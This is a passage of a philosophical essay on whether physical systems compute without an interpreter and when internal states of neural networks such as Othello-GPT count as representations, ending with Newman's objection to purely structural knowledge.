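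Chalmers's remedy relies on the fact that a computer's state has many parts, such as the separate bits of its memory. He required each part of the formal state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the physical parts to affect one another as the rules prescribe, for every combination of values. Ten bits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A clock fails this test because nothing else in the system affects it, and there is no reason to expect a wall to pass.

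This answers the claim that a wall runs WordStar, but it doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. The gate meets every conditional in the definition of AND if high voltage means 1, and every conditional in the definition of OR if high voltage means 0.

### What the gate does under any name

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation implies that AND and OR are two names for one thing in this case. As Ma and Kanai summarise the account, a mechanism computes by processing states according to rules that don't depend on the medium. The states could be voltages, gear positions or beads on a wire. Their basic types are called digits. Two physical states belong to the same digit if the mechanism processes them alike, as the gate does with 4.9 and 5.1 volts. Whether people write that digit as "1" or "0" is arbitrary, and the digit doesn't have to stand for anything, so there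 can be computation without representation.

An observer can choose separately, for each of the gate's three wires, whether high means 1 or 0. The 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings turn the gate into eight different functions: AND, OR, their negations NAND and NOR, and four mixed cases such as "the first input but not the second". Two inputs allow sixteen functions altogether, and no labelling of this gate produces the other eight, so the freedom to relabel supports Searle's point less than it first seems to. "Exclusive or", for example, is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so it gives each output for two of the four input pairs. The gate gives one output for a single input pair and the opposite output for the other three, and relabelling the wires cannot change that split.

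So an observer may choose which of eight names to give the gate, but its physics rules out any others. The gate doesn't need an interpreter to switch, and an engineer can describe and explain the switching in volts. At most, it needs an interpreter to be an AND gate in particular.

### A user that need not be conscious

It is less clear what counts as computing for unusual devices. Some people say, for example, that a protein computes its compact shape by folding into it. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues looked for a test that would settle such cases in *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), and arrived at a position between Searle's and Piccinini's.

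To test a theory, a physicist represents a real system by something abstract, such as an electron by a wave function, and calculates the abstract state m′ that the system should reach. The physicist then observes the system's actual final state and represents it abstractly as m. If |m′ − m| < ε, where ε is the acceptable error, the theory is good enough for the purpose. Engineers test a logic gate like this with many inputs. Once they trust their theory of the gate, they can reverse the procedure and use the physical process in place of the calculation. A user who wants to know 1 AND 1 encodes the problem by setting both inputs to 5 volts, lets the gate switch, and decodes the 5 volts at the output as 1.

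Horsman and colleagues define physical computing as the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. This definition gives a reason to exclude Putnam's rock. His observer could not learn anything from the rock, because he had to know the automaton's run before he could tell which minutes counted as state A.

It also requires a "computational entity" besides the machine, to do the encoding and decoding. Without these, on this view, there is only a physical system undergoing change. The entity has to be physically present and capable of the particular representation in question. A cat that walked across a keyboard and happened to type a program for solving a differential equation would not be solving one, because cats know nothing of differential equations. But the entity need not be human, biological or conscious, and it need not intend to compute. Horsman and colleagues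 would accept a pre-programmed AI system that uses a pocket calculator. They do exclude some conscious people. Before electronic machines, groups of people did long calculations in small portions, and someone who had no access to the encoding or the decoding was part of the computer rather than its user.

They insist that whether such an entity is present is an objective matter. Someone who watches a student closely can find out whether she is putting problems into the calculator and getting answers out.

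The definition oddly implies that a machine is no longer computing if the user leaves before reading the answer, even though it goes through the same changes. Horsman and colleagues accept this and compare the case to Egyptian inscriptions, which they say were only potentially communication before the Rosetta stone was deciphered. Popper asked for less, since his unread tables of logarithms needed only a possible reader. *Physical Computing* raises a different worry, that a theory built on mappings between physical and abstract states may run into Putnam's problem again. Requiring a tested theory and a real user partly addresses this.

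It is also unclear what can count as a user. Horsman and colleagues note that communication theorists treat circuits and photodetectors as senders and receivers. If a photodetector can encode, it must do so through what it physically does with light, unless another entity has to read it, and that entity needs a reader in turn. But if the photodetector's physical role is enough, a mechanist may ask why the gate's isn't. In a language model, the tokenizer might count as the user, since it encodes the text and decodes the output. Computing would then need a representing entity, but any laptop could contain one.

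### The argument for an experiencing mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, restores the demand for consciousness that Horsman and colleagues dropped. He works at Google DeepMind, though according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) he states twice in the paper that its conclusions are not his employer's. His target is computational functionalism, the hypothesis that experience arises from the right abstract causal structure in any material. He wants to show that no program could produce experience, because computing already presupposes it. That last claim rests on these steps:

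1. At the scale of chips and cells, physics is continuous. A transistor may settle at a stable voltage, which Lerchner calls discretization, but a stable voltage is not yet a symbol.
2. Computation needs a finite set of symbols. Someone has to impose it by treating many different physical states as one and the same symbol. This is "alphabetization".
3. Alphabetization ties physical states to concepts, and concepts exist only in an agent that has extracted them from its own experience. Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker, since "observer" sounds too passive to him.
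4. Computation therefore presupposes a being with experience. The true order is physics, consciousness, concepts, computation.

Lerchner supports the second step with the example of a melody. A device runs through a fixed series of voltages. Read with one key, the series is a tune; with another, the same tune backwards; with a third, a stream of share prices. The voltages don't determine which reading is correct, so Lerchner concludes that Piccinini's account still relies on a mapmaker but hides him.

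The first step is fairly harmless. Lerchner notes that the world may be discrete at the smallest scale but thinks this makes no difference. The second is partly right, since "1" is a matter of convention, as the gate example showed. But he also holds that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event that is invisible in the computation, and that the dynamics of the computation depend entirely on the mapmaker's rules. A gate responds alike to 2.0 and 2.1 volts because of how its transistors work, though an engineer designed them that way. And if a transistor burns out and the output stays at 0 volts, the machine starts giving wrong answers without anyone having changed a rule, so what it computes must also depend on the silicon. The melody is a single run, like Putnam's four minutes, and doesn't show what the device would do if someone pressed a button halfway through.

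The argument depends on its third step, which is the weakest. In the ordinary theory of implementation, the abstract states of the gate are 0 and 1, which are places in a truth table. Lerchner replaces them with concepts such as "red", which he takes to be physiological states of a living organism. Even if nobody could think of a truth table without ever having had an experience, it doesn't follow that a gate can behave as the table prescribes only if somebody thinks of the table. Similarly, people had to define the kilogram before they could say that a stone has a mass of two kilograms, but the definition didn't change the stone's mass.

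Lerchner anticipates a related objection, that clustering programs form abstractions without any experience. He replies that these programs do find groups, but that a group is "just a high-density region in a vector space" until an experience, of red for instance, makes it the concept of redness. That may well be true of concepts, but on his account a program that puts *cat* with *dog* has still found a cluster. He also gives a reason to leave content out of the explanation. He argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and that the machine would perform the same physical operations if its symbols referred to nothing. So if his argument is sound, nobody should call the process computation when there is no mapmaker, but the process would still happen.

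### Names, groupings and boundaries

Ma and Kanai accept that labels are relative to an observer but deny that structure is. People who describe a system as computing have to name its states, and the melody shows that these names are arbitrary. They also have to decide where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider. Ma and Kanai think that once someone has chosen the boundary and the variables, the system's own responses can settle how finely to divide its states. Unlike a name for a voltage, a choice of variables or of fineness can be wrong, because it can lead to predictions that fail when someone intervenes.

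On this view, a computational property belongs to the system itself only if it still holds under every renaming that doesn't change the dynamics. The property must also show in how the system's parts constrain one another and respond to interventions. A lookup table fails this second condition even if its output is perfect.

The four-word model from the previous section shows the difference. It stores one number for each word and gives *cat* a probability of ⅜ after *feed* and ⅛ after *drive*. If an engineer copies the voltages that store *car*'s number over those that store *cat*'s, the probability of *cat* falls to 1/6 after *feed* and rises to 3/10 after *drive*. A lookup table with the same predictions stores the two probabilities separately, so copying a single entry cannot change both. The outcome is the same whether the engineer calls the voltages numbers, notes or share prices.

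Lerchner anticipates this argument and says that anyone who picks out a physical state as a "hidden state" has already alphabetized it, meaning they have given it a name from a list. Ma and Kanai reply that picking out a state by what it does under intervention is not the same as naming it in this way.

Bishop and Nasuto, who side with Lerchner, are unconvinced by mechanistic accounts in general. They accept that a good computational description has to track a mechanism's causal structure, but in their view this only makes it an accurate map. They argue that the physical facts don't settle how to individuate states, where to draw the system's boundary or how to map physical states onto computational ones, and that natural selection doesn't settle this for brains either. One of their examples is a chess program whose output could control the pieces in a game or the coloured lamps in an art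 installation.

A gate with three voltage levels, of a kind the philosopher Oron Shagrir brought into this debate, supports their objection more strongly than the AND/OR case does. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and middle for every other combination. If high means 1 and low means 0, an observer who counts middle as 0 has an AND gate, and one who counts middle as 1 has an OR gate. Here the observers group the voltages differently, so Piccinini cannot treat their dispute as one about names.

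He could answer that the gate processes all three levels differently and so has three digits, which means each observer leaves out a distinction that the gate makes. If the next circuit responds only to the high level, middle and low have the same effect on the larger system, and the AND description fits that system best. But which description fits best depends on how much of the surroundings one includes, which is the choice of boundary that Bishop and Nasuto object to. Ma and Kanai concede that the independence of structure is conditional on such choices, and that different measures of the right level of fineness may give different answers for the same machine.

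Still, both two-valued descriptions follow from the three-level table, and both are true of the gate. A description on which two low inputs give a high output is false, whoever offers it. Scientists often have several correct descriptions of the same thing. A doctor can describe the heart as both a pump and a gland, and nobody concludes that doctors create the heart's activity. Bishop and Nasuto establish only that the physical facts may not determine a single computation. They also grant that a purely functional description of an evolved mechanism, in terms of what it contributes to survival, may need no outside interpreter.

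### Whether the order depends on the label

If the labels are relative, is the order relative too? Suppose a machine stores the positions of four words, using two memory cells for each word, with each cell at 0 or 5 volts. The table shows the positions under different readings.

| Word | Left cell | Right cell | Read left to right | Read left to right, high as 0 | Read right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
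| cat | 0 V | 0 V | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| dog | 0 V | 5 V | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| van | 5 V | 0 V | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| car | 5 V | 5 V | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Inverting the ones and zeros changes every number but leaves the distances the same, so *cat* and *dog* are still one unit apart. Reading the cells in the opposite direction does change the distances, and *van* is now closer to *cat* than *dog* is. So the voltages in memory do not by themselves determine which words are near each other. To that extent Searle and Lerchner have a point about the order as well as the label, and it applies to anyone who thinks the chip alone fixes the distances in an embedding.

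If the cells are connected to a lamp so that the left cell adds twice as much current as the right one, the four words give 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of current. Someone who reads the cells from right to left and expects *van* to make the lamp only slightly brighter than *cat* will see that this is wrong. The wiring fixes the order of the words, up to the harmless inversion. In a language model, the circuits that multiply vectors play the same role as the lamp, because they give some bits far more effect than others on the voltages that follow. The order is physical, but it is a property of the whole running machine, not of its memory alone.

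This result fits Bishop and Nasuto's own distinction between signals and symbols, which they take from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer. Signals, such as 5 volts in a circuit, belong to the physical world, while symbols have meaning and belong to the human world. Logical operators can combine signals entirely within the physical world. If so, a machine can group signals without an interpreter, and only the claim that it groups *words* requires people.

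Lerchner also argues that information in the strict sense requires a finite alphabet with probabilities, and that only a cognitive agent can define one. If he is right, the order itself depends on an agent. In the river example, where position carried information about size, somebody did choose the line between large and small pebbles, and a different line would give a different number of bits. If the line is so low that every pebble counts as large, position carries 0 bits. But if the river has mixed the pebbles so well that size and position are independent, every line gives 0 bits. So a choice of categories can hide an order but can't create one. Shannon's measure doesn't need the categories either, because it also applies to continuous quantities, where it is the value that the number of bits approaches as the categories get finer.

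An observer could get a full bit out of well-mixed pebbles by defining "large" as "lying upstream", whatever the pebble's actual size, and "small" as the rest. Position would then predict "size" perfectly, because the definition of "size" would already include position. Putnam did the same with the rock when he defined state A by the minutes in which he needed the rock to be in it.

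## When an internal state counts as a representation

A machine can group signals without any of its states representing anything. Philosophers usually start with correlation when they define representation. Correlation is very common, so they add conditions, such as that the system uses the state and that the state can be wrong. Each added condition rules out more states.

### Tree rings, a thermostat and a false alarm

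Many trees grow a wide ring in a wet year and a narrow one in a dry year, so a forester can work out past rainfall from a stump. Fred Dretske built his theory of content on relations of this kind in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In his account, a signal carries the information that something is so only if its probability is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given the prior knowledge alone.

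Suppose half of all years are wet and ring width matches the rainfall nine times in ten. A wide ring then fails Dretske's condition, because it makes a wet year only 90 per cent probable. Ring width still carries about 0.53 bits of information about rainfall by Shannon's measure, the same as for the pebbles. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses Shannon's weaker notion and requires only that the two variables share more than 0 bits.

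On either measure, the rings are not yet representations. Mutual information is symmetric, so past rainfall carries as much information about the rings as they do about it, yet nobody thinks the rain represents the rings. The tree also doesn't use its rings as a record of the weather. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, borrows the example of a "weather rock" that hangs from a tree at an Australian club. According to a sign, a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. The rock also expands in the heat, so it carries information about temperature too, though this is much harder to read off.

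A thermostat does use the information. In a simple one, a strip of two metals bends as it cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. If someone bends the strip by hand in a warm room, the heating still comes on, so the device acts on the bend. But if someone holds a match under the strip in a cold room, the heating stays off, and it is unclear whether the strip is wrong. Its shape is correct for its own temperature. It is wrong only if it represents the temperature of the room, and nothing about the metal determines whether it does. Müller says the strip measures temperature because somebody put it there for that purpose, which makes it a representation for us.

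Suppose a smoke alarm also goes off when someone has a hot shower. The household calls this a false alarm, but if the alarm represents whatever it correlates with best, it represents "smoke or steam" and has never been wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, part of the wider problem of explaining how a representation can be wrong. Dretske's strict condition, that a signal carries the information that there is smoke only if it makes smoke certain, doesn't solve it, because such a signal can't occur without smoke and so can't be false. Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about, whether or not it succeeds. The alarm has the function of indicating smoke, so it is wrong when steam sets it off. People gave the alarm its function, and many philosophers appeal to natural selection to explain functions that nobody assigned.

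### What a representation has to explain

A state can carry information and be used by the system without being a representation. When a cyclist squeezes the brake lever, a cable tightens and the pads close on the wheel. The tension in the cable carries information about the squeeze, and the brake depends on it, but calling the tension a representation of the squeeze adds nothing, because the cable's pull fully explains why the pads close.

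William Ramsey's "job description challenge", as Coelho Mollo describes it in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, is to show how a physical state can play a distinctively representational role. In a 2017 passage that Yetman quotes, Ramsey complains that researchers now call any causal step between a network's input and output a representation. He says this reduces the representational theory of mind to a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

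A map meets Ramsey's demand more easily than a cable does. Shea (2018) explains why in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, using the idea of an exploitable structural correspondence. A robot that works in four rooms along a corridor might store the kitchen as 1, the hall as 2, the study as 3 and the bedroom as 4, and subtract these numbers to work out how much charge a trip will need. The difference between the kitchen and the bedroom is 3, which matches the number of doorways between them. If a programmer swaps the numbers for the hall and the bedroom, the robot calculates a difference of 1 for the same trip and sets off with too little charge, and the natural explanation for its stopping halfway is that its map is wrong.

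The correspondence is exploitable under two conditions. The robot's processing must be sensitive to the relation between its internal states, here the numerical difference, and the matching relation in the world must matter to its task. Coelho Mollo points out that without these conditions, far too many correspondences would qualify. The numbers 1 to 4 also match the order of the first four American presidents, but the robot has no task that involves presidents. The condition on processing resembles the example of the lamp and the memory cells, where the wiring determined which of two orders the machine used.

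One of Shea's animal cases is the cognitive map in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region with cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. One cell's firing only correlates with a place. For the cells to form a map, the relations between them must also match the relations between places, and the rat must use the relations between the cells to find its way.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions of this sort into criteria for neural language models. Suppose a network has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". Its internal state represents the subject as plural if it meets three criteria:

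- **Information:** the state carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to choose the verb, so changing the state to "singular" makes it write "is".
- **Misrepresentation:** the state can be wrong, for instance when the nearby word "cabinet" pushes it to "singular" and the network writes "is" by mistake.

Yetman accepts what Harding says about information and most of what Harding says about use, but objects to tying a representation to one task. A map of Toronto should help its owner get from any point in the city to any other, not just from the station to one shopping centre. He therefore asks whether a state supports *robust* behaviour, which persists through small changes in circumstances.

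Yetman also drops the criterion that a representation must be able to misrepresent. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with a map that gets only the highways right as with a perfect one, and someone who consistently holds a perfect map upside down will get lost. So a map's accuracy or inaccuracy alone doesn't explain whether its user succeeds. That seems correct, but it isn't a reason to drop the criterion, because Yetman's faulty map can still be wrong, and is wrong about most of Toronto. Without the possibility of error, nothing distinguishes a map of the city from a sheet of paper that merely correlates with it. Yetman offers his conditions only as sufficient for representation, not as necessary.

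### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers have tested language models against conditions like these since 2022, when Li, Hopkins and colleagues presented Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square.

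Li and colleagues trained a small eight-layer language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of squares, such as "C5" or "D6", and the model learned to predict the next one. It had 60 possible tokens, one for every square except the four that are full at the start. The training data didn't specify that C4 is next to C5, or even that there was a board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memory can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on ordinary games.

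Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) off the network's internal vectors. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Simple linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, but probes with one extra layer got the error down to 1.7 per cent. Because a powerful probe might compute the board state itself from traces of the moves, they also trained the same probes on a network with random weights. The error there never fell below 25 per cent, so the probes' accuracy depended mostly on what the trained network had learned. This establishes that the network's states carry information about the board, but not that the network uses that information.

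*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a story. Someone playing Othello hears an unseen caller announce moves that are nearly always legal, and then finds a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact position. The player concludes that the caller is tracking the board and basing the calls on it. But the seeds could be a by-product that the caller never looks at. To find out whether the caller uses them, the player would have to move a seed and listen to the next call.

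Li and colleagues did the equivalent. They took a game in progress, chose one square and adjusted the network's internal vector until the probe gave a different answer for that square. Formally, they moved the vector x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α is the size of the step. They repeated the change at each later layer, because those layers still had access to the original moves. If the network uses its record of the board, its predictions should now be the legal moves on the altered board.

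"Emergent World Representations" describes a test of whether a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello uses the board position encoded in its activations. The researchers changed the activations to encode a different position, using 1,000 positions possible in real play and 1,000 that no legal game could reach. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move left out as an error. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 for the possible positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the impossible ones. This shows that the network used the encoded position to predict moves. The impossible positions are the most important evidence, because no game in the training data could have led to them.

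The same experiment also shows what happens when the network's state is wrong. After the change, the state encodes a square as black when it is white in the actual game, and the network predicts moves that fit the state rather than the game. A wrong representation should have this effect, though Li and colleagues had to introduce the error themselves. In one case they describe, the next layer restored the square's original colour, and the new colour lasted only when they repeated the change.

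The evidence for a map in Shea's sense is weaker. When Li and colleagues plotted the directions that their probes used for the 64 squares, neighbouring squares tended to lie near one another, and the plot looked somewhat like a board. The plot for the random network showed a jumbled version of the same grid. The match between distances in the plot and distances on the board is an exploitable correspondence only if the network uses those distances to compute which discs to turn over, which a plot can't show.

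### Finding the network's own categories

The linear probes had failed because of how people labelled the squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that Othello-GPT distinguishes "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Suppose the network gives a square +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gets +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so no fixed threshold separates black from white. With the new labels, linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer. Simple vector arithmetic could then change the encoded board and, with it, the predicted moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this to show that the encoded board causally determines the network's output.

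This fits Ma and Kanai's point that a choice of variables, unlike a name, can be wrong. The researchers' first description of the board was true, but it used a different distinction from the network's.

Later work found the board in more networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even in a one-layer network, which suggests that a readable board is not in itself a sign of sophisticated processing. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven families of language models on the game, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and used methods from translation research to test how closely their internal spaces match. The paper presents its results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board. A close match makes it less likely that the board is a quirk of one design, but it doesn't show that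 each network uses the board, because all seven could share a structure that plays no part in their predictions.

Yetman also uses an example from a 2022 study of colour by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent after the rotation, compared with 13 per cent when the names were shuffled randomly. It could hardly have memorised the rotated pairs, so it must have used the relations between colours, as a structural correspondence requires. However, the scores are low, and the evidence is only behavioural because the study did not change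 any of the model's internal states.

Yetman uses both cases against the idea that language models are look-up tables, which simply store an answer for each input. A defender of the idea can reply that the table might be fuzzy. For example, a translation program might file English words by pairs of letters and translate the unfamiliar "kitty" as *chaton* because it looks like "kitten". Yetman answers that each file in such a table is already a learned representation of features of the input. That may be so, but the file represents spelling. If that is enough to count as a representation, then a language model has representations, but this doesn't show that it represents anything about kittens.

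### What a model of orbits did not learn

Othello-GPT only had to do the task it was trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a network carries over to a new task. Its example comes from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. His laws could also solve problems unrelated to orbits.

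Researchers trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which is easy to calculate with Newton's law. For our own solar system, they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly.

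Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

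Part of this test is harder than it looks, because the positions carry almost no information about the planet's mass, which is one of the two masses in the formula. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. The positions do give the distance between the planet and the sun, but three of the five formulas don't contain it.

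*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which sets out to explain the failure, says that gravitational forces did not emerge in the network's internal representations. This slightly overstates the result. Vafa and colleagues measured how the network adapts to a new task and deliberately did not look inside it. Their result is evidence that the network doesn't use forces, because a network that relied on them should have quickly learned to output them. A probe might still find some information about forces in the network's states. The network might also represent something other than forces, since a system that used ellipses as Kepler did would also predict well and fail this test. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, did recover the law of gravity from orbits, so orbital data can be enough for a network with the right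 constraints.

Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello. They randomly labelled every board position 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games and looked at the labels it predicted for other games. If the network relies on the board position, two games that reach the same position by different moves should get the same label, and games that reach different positions should often get different ones. They scored the network on both, with 1 as perfect and 0 as no better than an uninformative model. The table gives the scores for a transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT.

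| | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without earlier training on moves | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| After training on moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Vafa and colleagues found that learning to predict moves did not make the network treat identical boards more alike, and made it more likely to confuse different ones. In the four other types of network they tested, training did make the networks treat identical boards more alike, but it always made them more likely to confuse different ones too. A likely reason is that the networks tend to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

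This result and Li and colleagues' can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Li and colleagues changed squares that affected which moves were legal, and they tested the network on the task it had learned. Their interventions would also have succeeded with a network that tracks only as much of the board as it needs for the next move. If the task is defined as predicting legal moves, Othello-GPT meets Harding's criteria for representing the squares that matter to that task. The case is weaker by Yetman's standard, because someone with a map of the whole board should also be able to say quickly which player has more discs.

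What a state represents also determines whether it is in error. Suppose the network's state differs from the actual board by one disc, and that disc doesn't affect which moves are legal next. The state is mistaken if it represents the board, but correct if it represents the set of legal moves. Probes and interventions narrow down the possibilities, but what determines which of them the state represents is a further question.

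### Whether organising comes before representation

Fazi refuses to set representation aside because she holds that computers always encode information, whether in symbols or in long lists of numbers. She is right if every encoding counts as a representation. But then the random network in the Othello experiment also has representations, since it turns each move into a list of numbers, and Ramsey's complaint applies.

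Fazi's notion of representation is also thinner than Harding's, because it doesn't allow representations to be wrong about the world. When a chatbot invents a book that doesn't exist, she argues, the error exists only for people. For the model, its outputs are true in so far as they cohere with its own encodings. Its representations could presumably still clash with one another. Something like this happened in Othello-GPT when Li and colleagues altered a square and a layer restored it, without anyone having to judge the altered state wrong. But a thermostat also returns a room to its set temperature without recognizing an error, so the restoration doesn't show that the model recognized one.

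Denson would replace Kant's model of synthesis with one from the phenomenologists Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre. When someone walks around a tree, its sides come together into one tree before the walker reflects on them or forms a judgement. Husserl calls this "presencing", and Denson suggests that a language model works by an impersonal version of it. Fazi replies that presencing describes an encounter in lived experience, so applying it to a machine treats the machine as more like a human being, not less. Her objection to the example is fair, but Denson's claim that synthesis comes before reflection and judgement doesn't depend on the example, and one can test it on the systems described so far.

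The program that factored the table of four words put *cat* next to *dog*. The words' positions carry information about their contexts, but the program did nothing further with the positions. By the standards of Shea, Harding and Yetman, they therefore represent nothing for the program. It still organised the words, so organising doesn't require representation in their sense. But a model that goes on to predict words from those positions uses them. If an engineer copies *car*'s number over *cat*'s, the model's predictions for *cat* go wrong, so even this tiny model arguably represents something, though perhaps only which verbs go with which nouns.

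Othello-GPT started training with random weights, and organising the network produced its record of the board, so organising came first. The order is different in the trained network, which uses its record of the board to organise the earlier moves each time it predicts a new one. This isn't circular in the way Denson feared Kant's account was, because the network works out the board from the moves it is given. Fazi could answer that the moves are already representations. They are for the people who wrote down the games, but the network starts with 60 arbitrary tokens.

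Coelho Mollo's theory fits this order. He prefers the view that there is no representation without computation to the traditional one, in a slogan drawn from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that there is no computation without representation. Much like Piccinini, he defines computation by what a mechanism has the function of doing, not by what its states mean. He then uses computation to help explain representation. This avoids a circle, because a theory that defines computation by representation can't then explain representation by computation. It also supports Denson to some extent, since a system could compute, and so organise, without representing anything. But the theory relies on functions, and Coelho Mollo expects that any functions of future artificial minds would depend, directly or indirectly, on the minds of the people who make and use them.

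### Doing without representation altogether

Müller goes further and asks whether AI needs representation at all. He discusses the robots that Rodney Brooks built around 1990 to show that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a central model of the world. One of them, Allen, had a layer of simple circuits that kept it from hitting things, another that made it wander and a third that sent it to explore distant places. Müller argues that Brooks gave up central control rather than representation, because AI never had representation in the first place. In an ordinary program, a number may stand for a place in a room to the programmer, but this makes no difference to how the machine works.

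This argument is stronger against labels that programmers attach than against states that a network develops by itself. Nobody assigned a number in Othello-GPT to square E6. Researchers found the relevant state by its connection with the game, and changing it changed the moves as expected from that connection. Even Toto, one of Brooks's own robots, is a doubtful example of intelligence without representation. As it wandered, it built up a network of connected places that let it keep track of where it was. Brooks called this a map, and by Shea's standard it is one, although the robot had no central store for it.

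Müller also reports a standard AI textbook's criticism that robots of this type fail when they have to combine sensor readings over time in complicated ways. Othello requires this, because the colour of a disc depends on the whole game so far.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object to the starting point of most of these theories. They accept that states of an organism or a machine can covary with things in the world, but they deny that covariation is content. They think content requires conditions under which a state is true or accurate, and that it arises only with shared practices such as language, so simple minds get by without it. The tree rings example supports their objection to treating correlation alone as representation. The objection is more controversial when a system uses the correlation. Hutto and Myin could accept the Othello results, agreeing that an internal state matched the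 board and that later layers responded to it, and still deny that anything in this process was true or false.

Defenders of representation reply that attributing content to internal states is justified by what it explains. Shea counts internal states as representations when they stand in exploitable relations to the world and internal processes operate on them to perform a task. Yetman uses Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many different routes. Yetman argues that a purely physical account would need a new explanation for each route, whereas "it knows where the feeder is" covers them all. Similarly, the description "the network is treating this square as black" predicts the effect of an intervention even on boards that no game could produce.

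Hutto and Myin can reply that the match between the network's state and the board predicts those effects just as well, and that a match is only a physical relation. Frances Egan takes a middle position, that content is a gloss researchers put on a mechanism for their own purposes. All of them can agree on what happens inside Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether a mismatch with the board makes its state false or merely leads to illegal moves. If Hutto and Myin are right, a machine could have all the order that probes and interventions reveal, and use it successfully, without representing anything. Denson could then say "neither" even of a network that keeps track of a game.

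## Whether structure alone can refer to the world

If a network keeps track of an Othello board, its symbols don't necessarily name anything outside the computer. Denson doubts that organising information requires reference in this sense. A separate question is whether organising information can produce reference, turning a program's meaningless strings into words that name things.

Organising information doesn't seem to need reference. If an engineer renumbered the tokens consistently throughout the training text, the model would learn the same patterns under the new numbers, apart from the effects of its random starting weights. But reference helps to explain why the text has those patterns. *Cat* occurs near *feed* because people feed cats, so an explanation of how often the two words occur together would leave out the main cause if it never mentioned cats.

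### Swapping the animals and the vehicles

It is harder to say whether organising information can produce reference, and the table of four words shows why. If *cat* is exchanged with *car*, *dog* with *van* and *feed* with *drive* throughout the table, every count stays the same, and so does every distance the program calculates from the counts. With the words blacked out, a reader could work out from the numbers that the nouns fall into two pairs, but not which pair names animals.

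There are 4! × 2! = 48 ways to attach the six words to the rows and columns. Eight of them fit the counts, and four of these eight put the vehicles where the animals belong. A hint from outside the table about which row is *cat* would leave only two of the eight, which differ only in which of the last two rows is *car* and which is *van*.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that, beyond our own perceptions, we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations between things. Newman objected that this knowledge would be almost empty, because any collection with enough members can have any structure we like. Take six teacups, match each with one of the six words, and give each pair of cups the number that the table gives the matching words. The cups now have the same structure as the words. In general,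 if a relation R holds between members of one set, and f matches them one to one with the members of another set, then

S = { (f(x), f(y)) : (x, y) is in R }

is a relation on the other set with the same structure. To learn that the world has a certain structure would therefore be to learn only how many things it contains. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

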